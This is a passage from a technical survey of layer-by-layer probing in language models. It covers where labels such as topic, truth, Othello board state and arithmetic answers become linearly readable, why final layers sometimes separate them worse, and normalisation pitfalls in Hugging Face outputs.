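The two results may conflict less than they seem, because the measures differ. Only ten of the 32 embedding tasks train a classifier. The other 22 (nine on sentence similarity, six on clustering, four on reranking and three on matching pairs) compare the vectors directly, by distance or angle. Large variation unrelated to the label spoils such comparisons, as it did for the imaginary layer A in the previous section, but it need not affect a trained linear boundary. So a final layer could do badly on most of these tasks and still separate scientific fields almost perfectly. Odonnat and colleagues' finding supports this, since their trained classifiers gained only half a point from reading the residual stream at 60 per cent depth.

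The choice of token position matters too. Embeddings often average all the tokens in a text, whereas the last token has to collect the topic from the other positions through attention. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tried both kinds of vector on the same models. Their test used triplets: a sentence $a$, a paraphrase $p$, and a distractor $x$ that shares most of the words of $a$ but has another meaning. A layer passes if

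$$d(a,p) < \min\{\,d(a,x),\; d(p,x)\,\}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the vectors after scaling them to equal length. With averaged tokens, the pass rate often dipped in the middle layers before recovering. With the last token it stayed flat over the same depth or rose slowly. Changing the pooling was enough to change the shape of the curve.

The average is also close to its ceiling. If 14 of the 15 pairs of fields are already perfect, a rise in the average from 99.0 to 99.5 per cent means that the remaining pair improved from 85 to 92.5 per cent, so the trend with depth mostly reflects one ambiguous pair. If the final layer pushed the other fields closer together, but not across the boundary, the score would not fall. The labels are also coarse, with six broad fields compared with 77 kinds of request in one of the banking tasks.

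The measure is probably the most important of these differences, but neither group scored the same hidden states both ways.

### The middle of the network as a low point

Rizwan and colleagues also ran MTEB tasks at every layer, so the choice of benchmark can't explain why their results disagree with those of Skean and colleagues. They tested models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families and two models built for embeddings. On classification, pair matching, retrieval and sentence similarity, scores improved at first, dropped in the middle and recovered near the top. The drop came at about 40 to 60 per cent of the depth, close to where Skean and colleagues often found the best layer. The best scores usually came in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. Reranking scores stayed nearly flat, and clustering scores mostly improved with depth.

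The two groups also draw different conclusions from the same statistic, the entropy of the token vectors within one prompt:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between those vectors. If the vectors spread evenly over $k$ directions, $S$ equals $\log k$, so low entropy means a few directions dominate. In left-to-right models, entropy falls in the middle layers and then rises again. Skean and colleagues link the low point to good embeddings, reasoning that compression removes noise. Rizwan and colleagues found the same dip, but their scores were weak around it and became strong only after entropy started to rise.

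A difference between Pythia and newer models could explain only part of the disagreement, because Odonnat and colleagues found their best classification results at about half depth in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, where Rizwan and colleagues found a dip. For sentence-level labels, the location of the peak is therefore unsettled even within one model family.

Token identity follows yet another pattern. Rizwan and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to identify the token the model had just received, rather than the one it would predict next. The probe applies a linear map to the hidden state and picks the token whose embedding is closest in direction to the result. On Wikipedia text, its accuracy was highest in the earliest layers and lowest across roughly the middle half of the network, then partly recovered before dropping again near the end.

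The recovery in later layers means the middle layers must still hold much of the token's identity in a form that a linear probe reads badly. In a left-to-right model, the positions before a token can contain it only as a guess from context, so attention can't retrieve a lost token from them. A later layer can make the token readable again only if the state at its own position kept it, so a dip in a sweep doesn't prove that the model has discarded the information.

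### True statements and solvable problems

Labels such as "true" and "solvable" are closer to answers, because a model may have to work them out. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on the last token's state at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish true statements from false ones. They scored the probes on held-out statements by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For simple facts, such as which country a city is in, the probes were nearly perfect from about layer 8 of 32. Negated facts and pairs of facts also became separable in the early to middle layers. Statements that require counting over five or six cities became separable only in much later layers, as did equations such as "37 + 15 = 52".

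But probes at layer 8 don't reliably detect truth. When Poulis and colleagues applied the probes for simple facts to negated ones, those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This is likely because the early states encode whether the city and the country belong together. That coincides with truth in "The city of Paris is in France", but "The city of Boston is not in Australia" is true even though the two places don't belong together.

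The probes for simple facts worked on both affirmative and negated statements only from the middle layers on. Poulis and colleagues compared a general direction, which separates true from false in the same way for all statements, with one that reverses under negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and the general one about 9 per cent. At layer 12 each explained about 33 per cent, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more of the variance. Testing each layer on simple facts alone would have shown near-perfect separation before the general direction was well developed.

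The peak also depends on the prompt. Without any instruction, the probes for equations with one or two operations improved abruptly at a particular layer. When Poulis and colleagues put a question before each statement asking whether it was correct, and "Answer:" after it, probe performance rose gradually and peaked only in the final layers. At that last position the model is about to output its answer, so the label nearly coincides with the next token, which may be why the peak moved towards the output.

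Earlier studies of truth often chose a single layer, and some used the scatter ratio to choose it. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks, so a layer chosen on simple facts may be the wrong one for equations.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tested models on 313 solvable mathematical problems and 1,102 altered versions that lack necessary information or contradict themselves. The models wrote out their reasoning, and Xiros and colleagues applied linear probes at 20 evenly spaced tokens in each text. One probe predicted whether the problem was actually solvable. Another predicted whether the model's text treated it as solvable, as judged by a second language model. Probe performance typically peaked in the middle to late layers, then levelled off or fell slightly. The peak was at layer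 16 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama models and layer 18 in the 4-billion Qwen models, both halfway through the network. For the 30-billion Qwen models, they chose layer 36 of 48.

These peaks are approximate because the researchers probed only a sample of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the signal for whether a problem really has a solution was also weak, with an AUC of 0.655 at layer 16, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The AUC for the model's stated view was 0.844 at the same layer. The researchers probed tokens throughout the written reasoning, so the result may not hold for the last token of a prompt, such as "=".

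Xiros and colleagues also added the probe directions to the hidden states during generation. When they suitably limited the timing of this intervention, the Qwen models declined more of the unsolvable problems. In the Llama and Gemma models, it changed the probes' outputs but had no detectable effect on how often the models declined. So the layer where a probe works best may not be one where its direction controls the model's output.

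Other labels show a similar pattern across layers. Lee and colleagues note that probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity work best in the middle layers and less well in later ones, while probes for time and place stop improving about halfway through the model.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Changing the labels can turn a failed probe into a nearly perfect one, as the Othello example in the first section showed. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained that eight-layer model on 20 million random but legal games written as lists of moves. They then probed its hidden states for whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes' error never fell below 20 per cent, compared with about 27 per cent for an untrained network. Small neural networks used as probes reduced it to 1.7 per cent, so the researchers concluded that the model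 represents the board non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours". Their table gives these accuracies, in per cent, by numbered hidden state:

| Hidden state | Black or white, linear probe | Black or white, non-linear probe | Mine or yours, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
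| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

All three probes also had "empty" as a third label.

The linear probes for black and white levelled off at 75 per cent, apparently because they detected which squares were occupied but almost nothing about colour. About 53 per cent of the squares are empty, according to Li and colleagues, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed at random between black and white on the rest would score about 76 per cent.

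They fail on colour for the same reason that the linear probe in the previous section failed on evenness. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turns or "yours" on White's, and no weighted sum of whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" gives the colour.

Later accounts quote different parts of the last column. Lee and colleagues give 99 per cent at the fourth layer of a seven-layer model, while *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which extends the experiment to larger models, gives an error below 10 per cent. Both figures match the column, but the model has eight layers and the best accuracy is 99.6 per cent. The layer numbering is also doubtful. State 0 should be the embedding, before any layer, but Nanda and colleagues report that a probe there distinguishes empty from occupied squares only 76.8 per cent of the time. That is hard to reconcile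 with the column's 90.9 per cent on the harder three-way label. The last column probably starts after the first layer, which would put the 99 per cent after the fifth.

The choice of label affects which layer the peak falls in as well as how high it is. With black and white as the labels, Li and colleagues' linear probes did best after layer 3 and their non-linear probes after layer 7, and both lost nearly 3 points by the final layer. With "mine" and "yours", the last state in the table is only 0.1 points below the best. The rules may explain the difference, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, not on their colour.

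Nanda and colleagues also confirmed that the model uses the new label. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden states and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. But in the second half of the game, the correct list of moves was often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, so in those positions the model can't have needed the whole board in linearly readable form to find the moves.

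### Best depth and the gap to the final layer

| Study | Label | Best depth | Gap to the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | 32 embedding tasks | often near the middle | 2 to 16 points |
| Saglam and colleagues | scientific field | towards the final layers | little or none; close to the ceiling |
| Rizwan and colleagues | embedding tasks | usually the last few layers | varies; the final layer is not always best |
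| Rizwan and colleagues | current token | earliest layers | lower at the end, after a partial recovery |
| Poulis and colleagues | truth of simple facts | near-perfect from about layer 8 of 32 | no clear peak; close to the ceiling |
| Xiros and colleagues | solvability | layer 16 of 32 (Llama 8B), layer 18 of 36 (Qwen 4B) | none or slight |
| Li and colleagues | black, white, empty (linear probe) | layer 3 of 8 | 2.7 points |
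| Li and colleagues | black, white, empty (non-linear probe) | layer 7 of 8 | 2.9 points |
| Nanda and colleagues | mine, yours, empty (linear probe) | state 6, next to last in the table | 0.1 points |

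## Why a late layer can separate answers better than the final one

In most of the sweeps above, some earlier layer matched or beat the final one. Yet the proofs that language models should represent concepts linearly all concern the last layer, a mismatch that Lee and colleagues list as an open problem. Experiments that found non-linear structure most often found it in the last layer, though only a handful of studies bear on this. Lee and colleagues credit Skean and colleagues with an explanation of why intermediate layers often give better embeddings, but they don't think it settles why *linear* structure in particular should be clearer there.

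The proofs establish that a certain linear structure exists at the last layer, but they don't rule out as much or more of it at other layers, so the two sides are consistent.

### What the proofs assume

Both of the main proofs describe a language model by its last step alone:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y')\big)}$$

Here $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding direction for token $y$, and $\lambda(x)$ is the normalised final state that the unembedding multiplies after the model reads the text $x$, written $\mathrm{norm}(h^{(L)})$ in the first section.

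The first proof is by Park and colleagues (2024), and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates its set-up. It concerns concepts that distinguish pairs of tokens, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". A concept has a direction $\bar\gamma$ in the unembedding if the difference within every pair is a positive multiple of $\bar\gamma$. The formula above then gives

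$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\, \lambda(x) \cdot \bar\gamma$$

so a weighted sum of the state's entries measures the concept. Park and colleagues also define a direction that changes the concept when added to the state but leaves unrelated concepts alone. They show that the measuring direction and the changing direction correspond under a suitable inner product, which they call the causal inner product.

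Measuring distances between states requires a special inner product because the model's predictions don't determine those distances. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one can replace every state $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$ and every unembedding vector $\gamma$ by $A(\gamma - \bar\gamma_0)$, for any invertible matrix $A$ and constant vector $\bar\gamma_0$, without changing any probabilities. Each logit becomes $\lambda \cdot \gamma - \lambda \cdot \bar\gamma_0$, and the softmax cancels the second term because it is the same for every token. For example, multiplying one coordinate of every state by ten and dividing the same coordinate of every unembedding vector by ten changes no prediction, but it can change which states are nearest neighbours. The best linear boundary still separates the states equally well after such a change, so the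 theory supports linear probes at the last layer much better than it supports distance measures.

In the second proof, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to derive the shared direction from training (*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*). In their model of language, each token expresses a list of yes-or-no concepts, and no two combinations of concepts share a token. The text so far settles some of the next token's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not its gender.

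Let $f(d)$ be the state for a context $d$, and $g(c)$ the unembedding vector for the token with concepts $c$. Suppose the model has learned the same odds for concept $i$ in every context that leaves it open. Then for all these contexts

$$f(d) \cdot \big(g(c_{i \to 1}) - g(c_{i \to 0})\big) = K_i$$

where $c_{i \to 1}$ is $c$ with concept $i$ switched on and $K_i$ is the log-odds, which doesn't depend on the other concepts. The difference for "queen" and "king" and the difference for "woman" and "man" therefore have the same dot product with every such state. They can differ only in directions that those states never use, so within the space that the states span they are parallel.

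This assumption holds if the concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues admit that it is too strict for real language. Their second theorem replaces it with an argument about gradient descent. If a context determines concept $i$, one token in each pair should have almost no probability, so training keeps pushing the two tokens' scores apart. When the states are held fixed, there are only two contexts and the loss is simplified, this becomes a two-class problem in which gradient descent approaches the widest-margin boundary. The problem is the same for every pair, so all the differences approach the same direction.

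Neither proof models a stack of layers. Jiang and colleagues' $f$ assigns a free vector to each context, like a lookup table. In a real model, the state after layer 20 passes through the remaining non-linear blocks before the output, so the log-odds need not be a linear function of that state. The proofs also cover only concepts that the next token expresses. After "23 + 45 =", the next token doesn't express the first operand, because many operands lead to "68".

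There is no theory of the intermediate layers. A more practical question is what the last few blocks do to a label. Researchers have offered several answers, and more than one could be right.

### The last block's output has only one use

Later blocks at the same position build on the state at an intermediate layer, and later positions can attend to it. The output of the last block goes only to the final normalisation and the unembedding. Training therefore does not favour keeping the topic, the wording or the first operand readable in that output, except where they affect the next token.

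It gives no direct reason to delete them either, and what the blocks have written stays in the residual stream by default. This explanation therefore needs a further assumption, for example that late blocks cancel earlier information because it interferes with the prediction, or that they add so much new information that the earlier information is harder to detect with a probe trained on limited data.

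Two results from the previous section fit this explanation. The point where true and false equations separated most clearly moved to the final layers when the prompt asked for a verdict, and the Othello probes lost accuracy at the end of the network for "black" and "white" but hardly any for "mine" and "yours".

A direct test would train two probes on the same hidden states from sums such as "23 + 45 =", one for the answer and one for the first operand, with the same number of labels and training prompts for each. If next-token prediction causes the late decline, the operand probe should lose more accuracy than the answer probe between a late layer and the final one. Equal losses would count against the explanation.

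### Sharpening, and the four stages of inference

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed a more specific account of the last layers. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models mostly kept between 72 and 95 per cent of their accuracy. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, however, and so was swapping the last two layers in Pythia, though not in GPT-2. From these results and several other measurements, some of which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, they suggested that models work in four stages:

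| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | deleting or swapping the first layer ruins the output |
| Feature engineering | builds features from the context | probes improve, but the logit lens makes little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | turns features into candidates for the next token | from about halfway, the logit lens approaches the final prediction |
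| Residual sharpening | removes features that add noise to the prediction | suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

A prediction neuron is a unit in a feed-forward block whose output strongly raises the logits of a few tokens. A suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a few tokens. Lad and colleagues identified both kinds by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the network, peaked about 85 per cent of the way through and then declined. Suppression neurons were most common in the final layers, where the feed-forward outputs were also largest.

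If suppression neurons delete features, a probe for one of those features should do worse at the final layer. But Lad and colleagues suggest that these neurons may also lower the scores of invalid tokens and adjust the model's confidence. Neither requires losing the information a probe uses to predict a label. In some Pythia models, predictions became less certain in the last layers, so "sharpening" doesn't always describe what happens there.

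The final normalisation lets a block change the model's confidence without changing the answer. If the state is $(3, 1)$ and the unembedding uses only the first coordinate, normalisation divides by the root mean square, $\sqrt{5}$, and turns the 3 into 1.34. If the last block then adds 8 to the second coordinate, the state becomes $(3, 9)$, the divisor becomes $\sqrt{45}$, and the 3 becomes 0.45. All differences between logits shrink to a third of their size, so a token that was 20 times as probable as its rival is now only 2.7 times as probable. The first coordinate of the unnormalised state is still 3, and a linear probe can read it as well as before.

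Researchers could test the deletion account by replacing each suppression neuron's output in the last few blocks with its average over many prompts, then retraining the probe at the final layer. If the account is right, the probe's accuracy should recover, and by more than it does when they replace the outputs of the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Without such an experiment, the evidence shows only that neurons capable of deleting features are common in the layers where some labels become harder to read.

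Later studies have mostly examined the first stage. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) presents evidence that models assemble word representations from several tokens, and treats this as a core process. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, patched activations in Llama2-7B and traced the process for English words to layer 1, a much narrower location than the "early-to-middle layers" of previous work. In that layer, attention carries a signal from a word's earlier tokens to its last token, and the feed-forward block combines the signal with the last token's own embedding.

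Lad and colleagues call the stages a hypothesis and describe their boundaries as fuzzy. Their results are also averages over many tokens, which could hide what happens at a particular token, such as "=". A later study of in-context learning supports the step from the second stage to the third, but it found something different from sharpening at the end.

### Separability first, alignment later

In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied in-context learning, where a model gets a few solved examples in the prompt but no further training. They gave models eight labelled texts followed by a new one, such as a film review ending in "Sentiment:", and examined the hidden state at the last token. They tested separately whether the states for different labels could be told apart and whether the unembedding would separate them correctly.

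With two labels A and B, whose unembedding vectors are $E_A$ and $E_B$, the model gives A the higher score when

$$(E_A - E_B) \cdot h > 0$$

This is a flat boundary through the origin. If $S^*$ is the largest share of states that any such boundary classifies correctly, the model's accuracy can't exceed it:

$$\mathrm{Acc} \le S^*$$

The two are equal if no third token outscores both labels, which Yang and colleagues call output alignment, and if $E_A - E_B$ points in the direction that best separates the states, which they call directional alignment.

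States can be perfectly separable and still useless to the unembedding. Suppose the second coordinate of a state is exactly +1 for label A and −1 for label B, and the first coordinate is bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 2. A probe can always read the second coordinate without error. The error of the unembedding depends on the angle between $E_A - E_B$ and that coordinate:

| Angle | Probe error | Unembedding error |
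|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 50% |
| 45° | 0 | 31% |
| 10° | 0 | 0.2% |

Yang and colleagues tested seven Llama and Gemma models, from 2 to 70 billion parameters, on six classification datasets, and reported most results for Llama2-70B. In the early layers, the accuracy of a linear probe on held-out states rose quickly while measures of directional alignment stayed low. The probe's accuracy then levelled off, and these measures all rose sharply. The change was abrupt on film reviews. When they decoded the main directions of variation through the unembedding, layer 20 gave irrelevant tokens, but at layer 21 the label "negative" was already the second most probable token.

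Different attention heads seem to drive the two phases. Removing the 10 per cent of heads that attend most strongly to the previous token lowered the probes' accuracy and cut the model's accuracy from 80.6 to 33.1 per cent. Removing the same number of induction heads, which copy what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, left the states largely separable but destroyed their alignment, and the model's accuracy fell to 2.5 per cent. Removing random heads left it at 79.1 per cent.

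An accuracy of 2.5 per cent is far below what guessing among the labels would give, so the model must usually have ranked a token other than a label first. This probably also happens without examples, where probes could separate the states almost as well as with them, but accuracy was about 80 points lower. A model that hasn't seen "positive" and "negative" used as labels may well continue a review in some other way. Part of the alignment Yang and colleagues measure may therefore be the model learning the expected format.

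This account explains why a probe can decode a label well before the unembedding can, but not why a probe would do worse at the final layer. A similar gap between probe and unembedding appears in addition. Turning the states towards the unembedding is a rotation, which can't change how well the best linear boundary separates them. If a well-fitted probe loses accuracy between a late layer and the final one, the blocks in between have done more than rotate the states. Yang and colleagues' curves show the probe's accuracy reaching a plateau, and they don't report a later fall.

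Yang and colleagues report a small late decline in output alignment, measured as the accuracy of the logit lens. In most layers after the sharp rise, the blocks kept directions related to the label and filtered out others. In the last layers this reversed, and unrelated directions returned. Applying the unembedding a little early can therefore give slightly more correct labels than the model's own output. They connect this with earlier evidence that late layers write common, uninformative tokens.

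Unrelated variation also interferes in earlier layers. Keeping only the ten largest directions of variation before applying the unembedding raised accuracy by more than 10 points in some settings, especially in the layers just after alignment began to rise.

The two phases were much weaker when the prompt contained no examples, as is the case with a bare sum such as "23 + 45 =". Yang and colleagues also limit their framework to classification and warn that it may not extend to answers of several tokens. The two phases might be expected to occur in the same order in arithmetic, but this needs to be tested.

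### A few large directions

If values along a few directions unrelated to the label grow very large, distance measures can decline while the best linear boundary stays just as accurate, as in the imaginary layer A. The 8 added to the second coordinate in the normalisation example would have this effect if its size varied from prompt to prompt.

The evidence for this is indirect. Lad and colleagues found the largest feed-forward outputs in the final layers, but a large output need not vary much between prompts. Yang and colleagues measured the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which the states vary substantially. With examples in the prompt, it rose and then fell across the layers, so late states concentrated along fewer directions. Those directions increasingly separated the task's labels, which should help distance measures for that task but could hurt them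 for any other label. Without examples, the effective dimension rose all the way through the network, whereas this explanation requires it to fall in the late layers.

Researchers can test whether a few large directions cause the final layer's worse separation by rescaling each layer's states so that every direction has the same variance within groups, or by removing the largest directions, and then repeating the distance measure. If the final layer still trails by as much as before, large directions aren't the cause. They also can't explain a gap found with an unpenalised, well-trained linear probe.

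### Inputs unlike the training data

The final layers may also work poorly on unfamiliar inputs. In the March 2026 vision study, Odonnat and colleagues used a transformer with 86 million parameters, trained to classify ImageNet-21k images. They probed it on 11 other datasets, including flowers, pets, sketches and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, both clean and with added noise, blur or snow.

The frozen model's deeper layers did worse as the images moved further from its training data. Odonnat and colleagues then trained a copy of the whole model on each collection, and when they probed these copies, the end of the network gave the best results. They conclude that the decline comes mainly from the mismatch between training and test data. Skean and colleagues had attributed the early peak to predicting a sequence in order, but Odonnat and colleagues object that this earlier work tested its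 vision models only on ImageNet, which was part of those models' training data.

The retrained copies are a weak control because retraining both makes the images familiar and trains the last layer to separate the same labels that the probe later predicts. Training on those labels could account for all of the improvement, which would be another form of the next-token explanation. The clean and distorted versions of CIFAR-10 make a better comparison, since the labels and the frozen model stay the same. Performance fell more in the deeper layers on the distorted images, which supports a role for unfamiliar data.

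Odonnat and colleagues had no independent measure of how unfamiliar each collection of pictures was. They ordered the collections by the accuracy of the retrained models, so the ordering may partly reflect how hard the pictures are to classify. The results also come from a single vision model.

If data mismatch explains the final layer's deficit in a language model, the deficit should grow as prompts become less familiar. Researchers could test this by writing the same sums in common and rare notations, measuring familiarity by the average probability the model gives the prompt's tokens, and comparing the deficits. They would have to compare prompts on which the model is equally accurate, because harder prompts could lower the scores for other reasons. If the deficit were the same for both notations, data mismatch would be a poor explanation of it.

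### When the last state is already normalised

A jump or drop at the last point of a sweep can also come from the software. Many researchers collect hidden states with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which can return a list of states, one for the embedding and one for each layer, as well as a separate "last hidden state". The library's documentation page *Model outputs* warns that the last entry in the list doesn't always match that separate state, because some models apply normalisation or other processing to the last state before returning it. Example code in *model output tracing*, a guide to recording outputs in the same library, captures a state as each block finishes, before the final normalisation.

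A researcher who takes the earlier layers from the list and the final layer from the separate output may therefore compare unnormalised states with a normalised one. The same happens if the last entry in the list is normalised. The documentation doesn't list the affected models, so it is safest to check each model and library version. One check is to multiply the last state by the unembedding without normalising it first. If this reproduces the model's logits, the state is already normalised.

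The effect can be drastic. Take two states, $(1, 1)$ for one answer and $(3, 3)$ for another. Their root mean squares are

$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2 + 1^2}{2}} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{3^2 + 3^2}{2}} = 3$$

Dividing each state by its own root mean square gives $(1, 1)$ both times. A boundary halfway between the two states separates the answers perfectly before normalisation, but no method can separate them afterwards, because the states differed only in length. The learned constants applied next can't restore the difference, since they multiply both states in the same way.

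Normalisation can also make answers easier to separate. Suppose one answer has the state $(1, 1)$ and a second has four states, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. The first answer's state lies inside the shape formed by the other four, so no linear boundary can isolate it. After normalisation it is still $(1, 1)$, but the others become $(1.41, 0)$ or $(0, 1.41)$. The coordinates now sum to 2 for the first answer and 1.41 for the second, so a linear boundary can separate them.

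Mixing normalised and unnormalised states can therefore make the final layer look either worse or better than it is. It also changes the scale abruptly, which affects margins and probes with a penalty on large weights. Researchers can avoid this by plotting two complete curves, one with unnormalised states at every layer and one with the final normalisation applied at every layer. A drop at the end that appears in only one of these curves has to do with vector length, while a drop that appears only in the mixed curve is an artefact.

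### When the final layer should win

The final layer should do best when the label is the token the model is about to produce, because the unembedding is itself a linear classifier for that label. The final normalisation in Llama models doesn't alter this, since dividing a state by its root mean square can't change which token scores highest, and the learned constants can be multiplied into the unembedding's weights. So a linear classifier on the final layer, normalised or not, can always pick the same token as the model.

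The model's own accuracy sets a minimum for how well a linear readout can separate answers at the final layer. If a model gets 98 per cent of a set of sums right, and each answer is a single token, its unembedding is a linear readout that gets at least 98 per cent right. Suppose a trained probe scores 97 per cent at layer 25 but only 94 per cent at the final layer. The 3-point drop then comes from fitting, because the probe has missed a better classifier that the model already contains. This can easily happen with 1,000 possible answers, because at Llama-3-8B's width of 4,096 the probe has about four million weights to learn, perhaps from only a few thousand prompts. Testing the unembedding alongside the probe at the final layer would reveal the problem.

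When researchers keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, the final layer separates the answers with 100 per cent accuracy, so an earlier layer can tie with it but can't beat it. On prompts that the model gets wrong, the correct answer differs from the token the model produces, and an earlier layer may represent the correct answer more clearly than the final one does. Lad and colleagues cite earlier reports of models switching from a correct token to an incorrect one in the last layers.

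The guarantee covers only linear boundaries, so a late layer can still separate answers better when separation is measured by distance. The guarantee also covers only the next token. If a model writes 68 as "6" and then "8", the final state at "=" has to determine the "6" but might not encode the "8".

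## Where the answer to an addition becomes readable

Two studies have followed addition through every layer of a model. In one, the model writes a three-digit sum as a single token, and in the other it writes one digit at a time. In both, a trained probe can read the answer at much earlier layers than the unembedding can. The depths differ between the studies, and it isn't obvious how much of the addition the probes do themselves.

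### Carries, sums and digits in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct

*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) studied the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, which gets 97 per cent of sums of one- to six-digit numbers right. The prompts look like "Calculate: 23+45 = ", with a space at the end. At each of the 32 layers, Yan trained linear probes on the hidden state of that last space, from which the model predicts the answer. A fifth of the prompts were held out for testing, and the scores are averages over five runs. A three-digit total is a single token with this prompt, as *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) confirms for the base model, so this one state has to determine the whole answer.

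| What the probe predicts | Data | Where it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the sum: a + b, b + a or a + a, where a is the larger number | 5,000 two-digit sums for each of the first two forms, 72 for the third | best around layer 10; near 100% on four-digit sums by layer 14 |
| Whether there is a carry at the units, tens or hundreds | 1,000 sums for each place, half with a carry | rises from layer 14, near 100% by layer 19 |
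| The sum, out of ten neighbouring values such as 500 to 509 | 400 sums for each value | near chance up to layer 8, sharp rise around layer 16, near 100% by layers 17 to 19 |
| Each digit of a three-digit sum | 1,000 sums | rises from the middle layers, levels off after layer 28 |

The paper gives layer 19 for the third row in its results but layers 17 to 18 in its analysis. Yan reads the table as a sequence of stages, starting with the structure of the formula, then carries and sums, then the digits of the result, and finally the output, but the labels support this reading less well than their names suggest.

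Because a is always the larger number, a probe can tell "45+23" from "23+45" by detecting whether the first number is larger. If the state holds the rough size of both numbers, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and use the sign. There are only 4,005 such pairs of two-digit numbers, so 5,000 samples must contain repeats, and some test prompts may have been in the training set. Still, the probe's success means that some information about both numbers has reached the last position by about layer 10, well before the two transfer layers that were enough in Mamidanna and colleagues' pruned model.

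The sum label is also easier to predict than it looks, because the values from 500 to 509 share their first two digits. The last digit identifies the sum, and it depends only on the last digits of the two addends, with no carry needed. A probe can therefore succeed even if the model hasn't put the whole sum together. The sum and carry probes reach their highest accuracy at about the same layers, so there is little evidence that carries come first. The classifier that Nikankin and colleagues trained on 1,000 candidate answers is a harder test, and it became accurate at about the same depth, from layer 16 upwards.

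The last row needs explaining, because a probe can find the last digit almost perfectly by layer 19 when the sums lie between 500 and 509, but needs about ten more layers when they can be any three-digit number. One explanation is that the model develops a general code for digits only in later layers, where the hidden states for 503, 613 and 873 begin to have something in common. Another is that the second probe had too little training data. It had about 800 prompts, compared with 3,200 for the first, and each hidden state has 4,096 entries. Repeating the digit experiment with ten times as many sums would help decide between these explanations.

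Carries also become harder to read after accuracy peaks. Accuracy for the hundreds place is highest around layers 19 and 20, then drops noticeably before partly recovering. The other two places show a similar dip. Yan suggests that later layers add material that interferes with information the model no longer needs, similar to the next-token explanation in the previous section. Each test set had only 200 sums, so a dip of a point or two could be due to chance.

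### Raw sum, carry and carry potential

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, used a longer task and a different tokeniser. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, has 36 layers and treats every digit as a separate token. They gave it 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers and recorded the hidden state from which it predicts each digit of the total. The prompt asked for only a number, and the reply was prefilled with the addition problem and an equals sign. They stopped recording at the first wrong digit, so the digits before each recorded state were all correct. Qwen3-4B got only 28 per cent of the test sums completely right.

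The model writes the leftmost digit first, although carries come from the right. To describe what it needs at each step, Wen and colleagues use three quantities. The raw sum $r_p$ adds the digits in the column at position $p$, counted from the left. The input carry $c_p$ is the amount brought in from the next column to the right. Together they give the digit to write:

$$s_p \equiv r_p + c_p \pmod{10}$$

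The third quantity, the carry potential, is the total of everything to the right, measured in units of the current column:

$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}, \qquad c_p = \lfloor \Phi_p \rfloor$$

In their example, 123 + 392 + 136, the units add up to 11, the tens to 14 and the hundreds to 5. For the hundreds digit, the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the digit is 5 + 1 = 6, which matches the total of 651. With three addends the potential is always below 3, so the carry is 0, 1 or 2.

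The potential records how close a carry is to changing. One of the paper's real examples is

$$651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401 = 1315288899060$$

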